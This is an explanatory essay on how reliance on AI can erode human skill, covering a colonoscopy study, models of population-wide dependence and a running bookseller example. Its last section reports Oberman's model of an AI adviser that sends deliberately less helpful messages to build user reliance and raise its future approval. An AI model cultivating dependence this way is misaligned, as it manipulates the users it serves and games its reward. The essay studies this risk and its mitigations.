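Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* describes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies at four centres by 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies they did before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the true fall could plausibly have been between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and that exposure to AI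 still predicted a lower detection rate after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational. Once the centres had AI, they chose at random which examinations would use it, so doctors were not saving the harder patients for the AI. But neither the choice of centres nor the timing of adoption was random, and the study had no comparison centres without AI. Other changes over those months, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could have contributed to the fall.

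Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of a negative effect on the doctors' "behaviour", which could mean that they looked less carefully once they were used to having help. They could reverse that by paying attention, whereas regaining a lost skill would take practice. There is also evidence against a loss of skill, including a study of the same kind of tool by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a "reassuring signal".

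If the Polish doctors did get worse, they would have had trouble noticing, because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually sees nothing wrong. Ruth has the same problem in bookselling, because she sees which of her books fail to sell but not how well the ones she left out would have sold.

People who delegate a task before learning it have no skill to lose. The director's successor, who may never have screened suppliers by hand, would be in a similar position. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI were not significantly more productive and scored 17% lower on a later test of what they had learned. AI users who put in more thought, for instance by asking the AI to explain concepts, did not fall behind on the test.

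### Why a population may not go back

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models what happens when many people adopt AI and lose skill as they use it. A person who works without AI earns s, her own skill, which lies between 0 and 1. A person who works with AI earns b, the same for everyone. Skill changes at the rate

λ(1 − s) while she works alone, and −λs while she relies on AI

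so practice moves her towards full skill and reliance moves her towards none. From time to time she compares her earnings with those of a randomly chosen person who works the other way, and the more that person earns by comparison, the more likely she is to copy them.

Suppose nobody uses AI yet and everyone has full skill. The first person to try AI earns b while everyone else earns 1, so AI spreads only if b is above 1.

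Suppose everyone has relied on AI for so long that they have no skill left. Lambiotte calls a person who starts working alone a holdout. A holdout earns almost nothing at first and improves with practice, but may give up at any time. The population returns to working alone only if each holdout wins over, on average, more than one AI user before giving up. Lambiotte showed that this happens exactly when a holdout's average skill over the time she holds out is greater than b.

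That average depends on ρ, which is how long people typically stick with one way of working divided by how long their skill takes to adjust to it. If people reconsider about once a week and skill takes about five weeks to adjust, they stay with one method for about two weeks on average, and ρ is 0.4. Holdouts then give up before they become very skilled, and the population goes back to working alone only if b is below 0.32. If skill adjusts twice as fast, ρ is 0.8 and the threshold rises to 0.49.

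If pay had almost no effect on whom people copied, the threshold would be ρ/(1 + ρ), or about 0.29 and 0.44 in these two cases. The threshold is somewhat higher than this because the least skilled holdouts give up first, which raises the average skill of those who remain.

When b is between the two thresholds, a population keeps doing what it already does. At b = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4, people who have never used AI get a payoff of 1 and have no reason to start. People who have come to rely on it get 0.6 and keep using it, although with practice they could all get 1. If reliance did not erode skill, there would be a single threshold at b = 1, and people would drop AI as soon as its payoff fell below that of their own work.

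Only the speed of relearning, not the speed of skill loss, affects the threshold for going back, because a holdout in a population that has long relied on AI starts with no skill either way. This suggests retraining would do more to make a return possible than tools that slow the loss. The speed of loss matters earlier, when it determines how easily a population becomes dependent on AI.

Lambiotte also simulated a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, by raising b from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returning it to 0.6. People in the simulations occasionally picked a method at random. If they reconsidered their choice once a week, no simulated population still relied on AI long after a 15-week advantage ended, but all of them did after a 17-week advantage. When skill eroded four times as fast, about 11 weeks were enough for lasting reliance on AI. Ruth's Christmas arrangement also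 lasts about 17 weeks, but the match means little because Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, and because part of the simulated time passes while AI spreads from a few users to the rest.

The outcome also depends on who has the remaining skill. In one set of simulations, skill held by people working without AI influenced the outcome about three times as much as the same amount held by AI users, because AI users keep losing skill until they switch. A trade in which a few practised people still work by hand may therefore be better able to go back than its average skill suggests.

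Widespread use of AI can also weaken dependence on it, because unassisted work becomes more distinctive. If every bookshop uses the same AI, they all stock much the same books, and a shop whose owner chooses by hand stands out. When Lambiotte modeled AI-assisted work as losing value as more people used it, going back became easier, and if the loss was large enough, the population settled on a mixture of assisted and unassisted work. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) independently reached similar conclusions in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, and added that widespread use may be harder to reverse when the AI's output is more varied, because users lose less of their originality.

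### What foresight would change

In Lambiotte's model, people compare their own earnings with other people's, without considering what they would earn after switching. Experts therefore take up AI without allowing for the skill they will lose, which makes dependence more likely. But a return to working without AI also becomes more likely, because AI users copy a skilled holdout without allowing for the skill they have already lost.

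Suppose an AI user learned how little skill she had left but looked only a week ahead. At b = 0.6 she would never take the task back, because she would earn far less than 0.6 in her first week without the AI. If she looked further ahead, she would take it back. With skill that takes five weeks to adjust, her weekly earnings would pass 0.6 in the fifth week, and she would be ahead overall after about eleven weeks. So knowing about her lost skill would help her return only if she also knew that she could regain it and was willing to wait.

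Foresight would also affect the decision to start using AI. During the temporary advantage, AI yields 1.2 a week and an expert's own work yields 1. An expert who used AI for 16 weeks would gain 3.2 in total, but would then lose about 4.8 while relearning. The advantage would have to last about 25 weeks for using AI to be worthwhile. These rough calculations ignore impatience and the influence of other people. Lambiotte left forward-looking decisions for later work.

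Even perfect foresight does not help if the person who decides is not the person who loses the skill. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, study firms that decide how much their workers use AI. As *The Capability Transfer* (2026) summarises their result, workers can end up worse off over their lives than they would have been without AI if the decision-maker has a shorter horizon than the worker, or if the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker. *The Capability Transfer* applies the same reasoning to managers who move on before their organisations bear the consequences.

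Aouad and colleagues also gave foresight to the people in their model, who choose how hard to work and build skill through effort. People with foresight put in more effort than those without it, but their effort still fell as the AI improved. So someone can forecast correctly and still lose some skill. Letting a skill go can be sensible if the AI is good enough, just as Ruth need not learn to bind books.

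People who want to keep a skill could fix in advance how much they delegate. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who delegates more whenever the AI appears to outperform her. Depending on her initial skill and delegation, she ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing or with no skill and delegating everything. If she starts with less skill, it takes less delegation to lead her to lose it all, and a better AI makes that outcome more likely.

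If she instead delegates a fixed share of her tasks, her skill settles at the same level wherever she starts. With Huang and Vishnoi's illustrative settings, someone who delegated half her tasks would keep a third of her potential skill, and someone who delegated three-quarters would keep a seventh. These figures depend heavily on how quickly skill fades through disuse, which would vary by task. They suggest that Ruth may preserve less skill than she would think by placing one order in four by hand, although she would also learn from each of those orders how much skill and interest she had left.

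Employers also have reasons to pay for such practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that keeps its workers involved so that they can take over when the AI fails. In the model, as failures become rarer, workers get less practice at handling them, so the firm has to involve them more to keep their skill from declining. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems for assigning work should give people some tasks that would otherwise go to an AI, and accept the small loss of efficiency.

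### An adviser that gains from being relied on

In all these models, the AI does not try to influence how much people use it. Oberman considers an adviser that might. The paper takes up an old idea in AI safety, that an AI which can only give advice is safe because people can ignore it. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. Because it is usually right, she stops checking, and a year later she still wants to go to the same places but can no longer work out the route alone.

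Oberman writes ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round of advice to the next according to

ε(next) = (1 − δ)·ε + η·(1 − ε)

δ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance. Flattering or engaging messages might have a high η. The adviser's messages build the stock here, rather than the person's own use as in Becker and Murphy's equation. The factor (1 − ε) makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches 1.

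If δ is 0.05 and every message has an η of 0.10, someone who starts with no reliance follows this path.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance (ε) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Reliance settles at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds, where the amount that fades each round equals the amount the messages add. It gets halfway there in a little over four rounds. If the adviser then stopped building reliance, what had built up would take about 14 rounds to fall by half.

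Whether the adviser gains by doing this depends on how far into the future its rewards count. In Oberman's model, its reward is the user's approval, and people who already rely on it approve of the same answer more because they question it less. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance. The less helpful message gets less approval now but leads to more in later rounds.

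Suppose the message costs 0.1 of approval, and each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval per round. A first message raises reliance by 0.10, so it earns an extra 0.10 in the next round, 0.095 in the one after, and so on as the effect fades. If the adviser values each round at 90% of the one before, these gains are worth about 0.62 today, six times what the message costs. In general, building reliance from zero pays if

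γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

where γ is the weight on the next round relative to this one, c is the approval lost now, and α is the approval that each unit of reliance adds. With the numbers above, the threshold is about 0.51. An adviser with a lower γ does best by always giving the most helpful answer. One with a γ of 0.9 does best by building reliance for good, so the user ends up following its advice two-thirds of the time.

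In Becker and Murphy's theory, patience helps protect people from harmful habits. In Oberman's model, the adviser does the planning, and a patient adviser is more likely to create the habit.

Erasing the adviser's influence at regular intervals can remove its incentive to build reliance. In one of Oberman's examples, where reliance builds more slowly, the best policy never includes building reliance if sessions last 15 rounds, but does if they last 16. A permanent limit on how far people follow the advice would reduce the control they could lose, but may leave the adviser with a reason to push them towards the limit. Neither measure would restore skills people had lost through disuse, and Oberman's model does not include skill loss.

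A well-meaning adviser does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose Ruth's AI always orders the books she would have chosen. She loses no money by relying on it, but if its choices later got worse, she would accept many of them anyway. Oberman counts this as a loss of power even if the choices never get worse.

The model shows when an incentive would exist, but not that any company acts on it. Oberman assumes that reliance raises approval and does not measure whether it does. If a developer trained its AI only on people's ratings of single answers, the AI would get no reward for approval in later conversations, so this incentive would be missing. But a company that sells subscriptions gains if customers still rely on its product next year, and it can change the product to encourage that.

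Oberman also treats how much of the advice people follow as separate from what they want, and leaves changes in what they want to future work. The model therefore cannot represent projection bias, because the user has no changing tastes to mispredict.

Sellers can also profit directly from customers who do not foresee their own habits. Oberman cites a 2024 model by Triviza in which a monopolist first sells such customers a habit-forming product for less than it costs to make, then later charges more than it costs to supply another unit.

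In the original worked example, if Ruth decided week by week, then after eight weeks the company could charge her nearly £6.60 a week more without losing her. In October she expected to be ordering by hand again by then, so a later price rise would not have worried her. If she had foreseen her habit, she could have asked for a fixed price before she started, when she was still willing to do without the AI.
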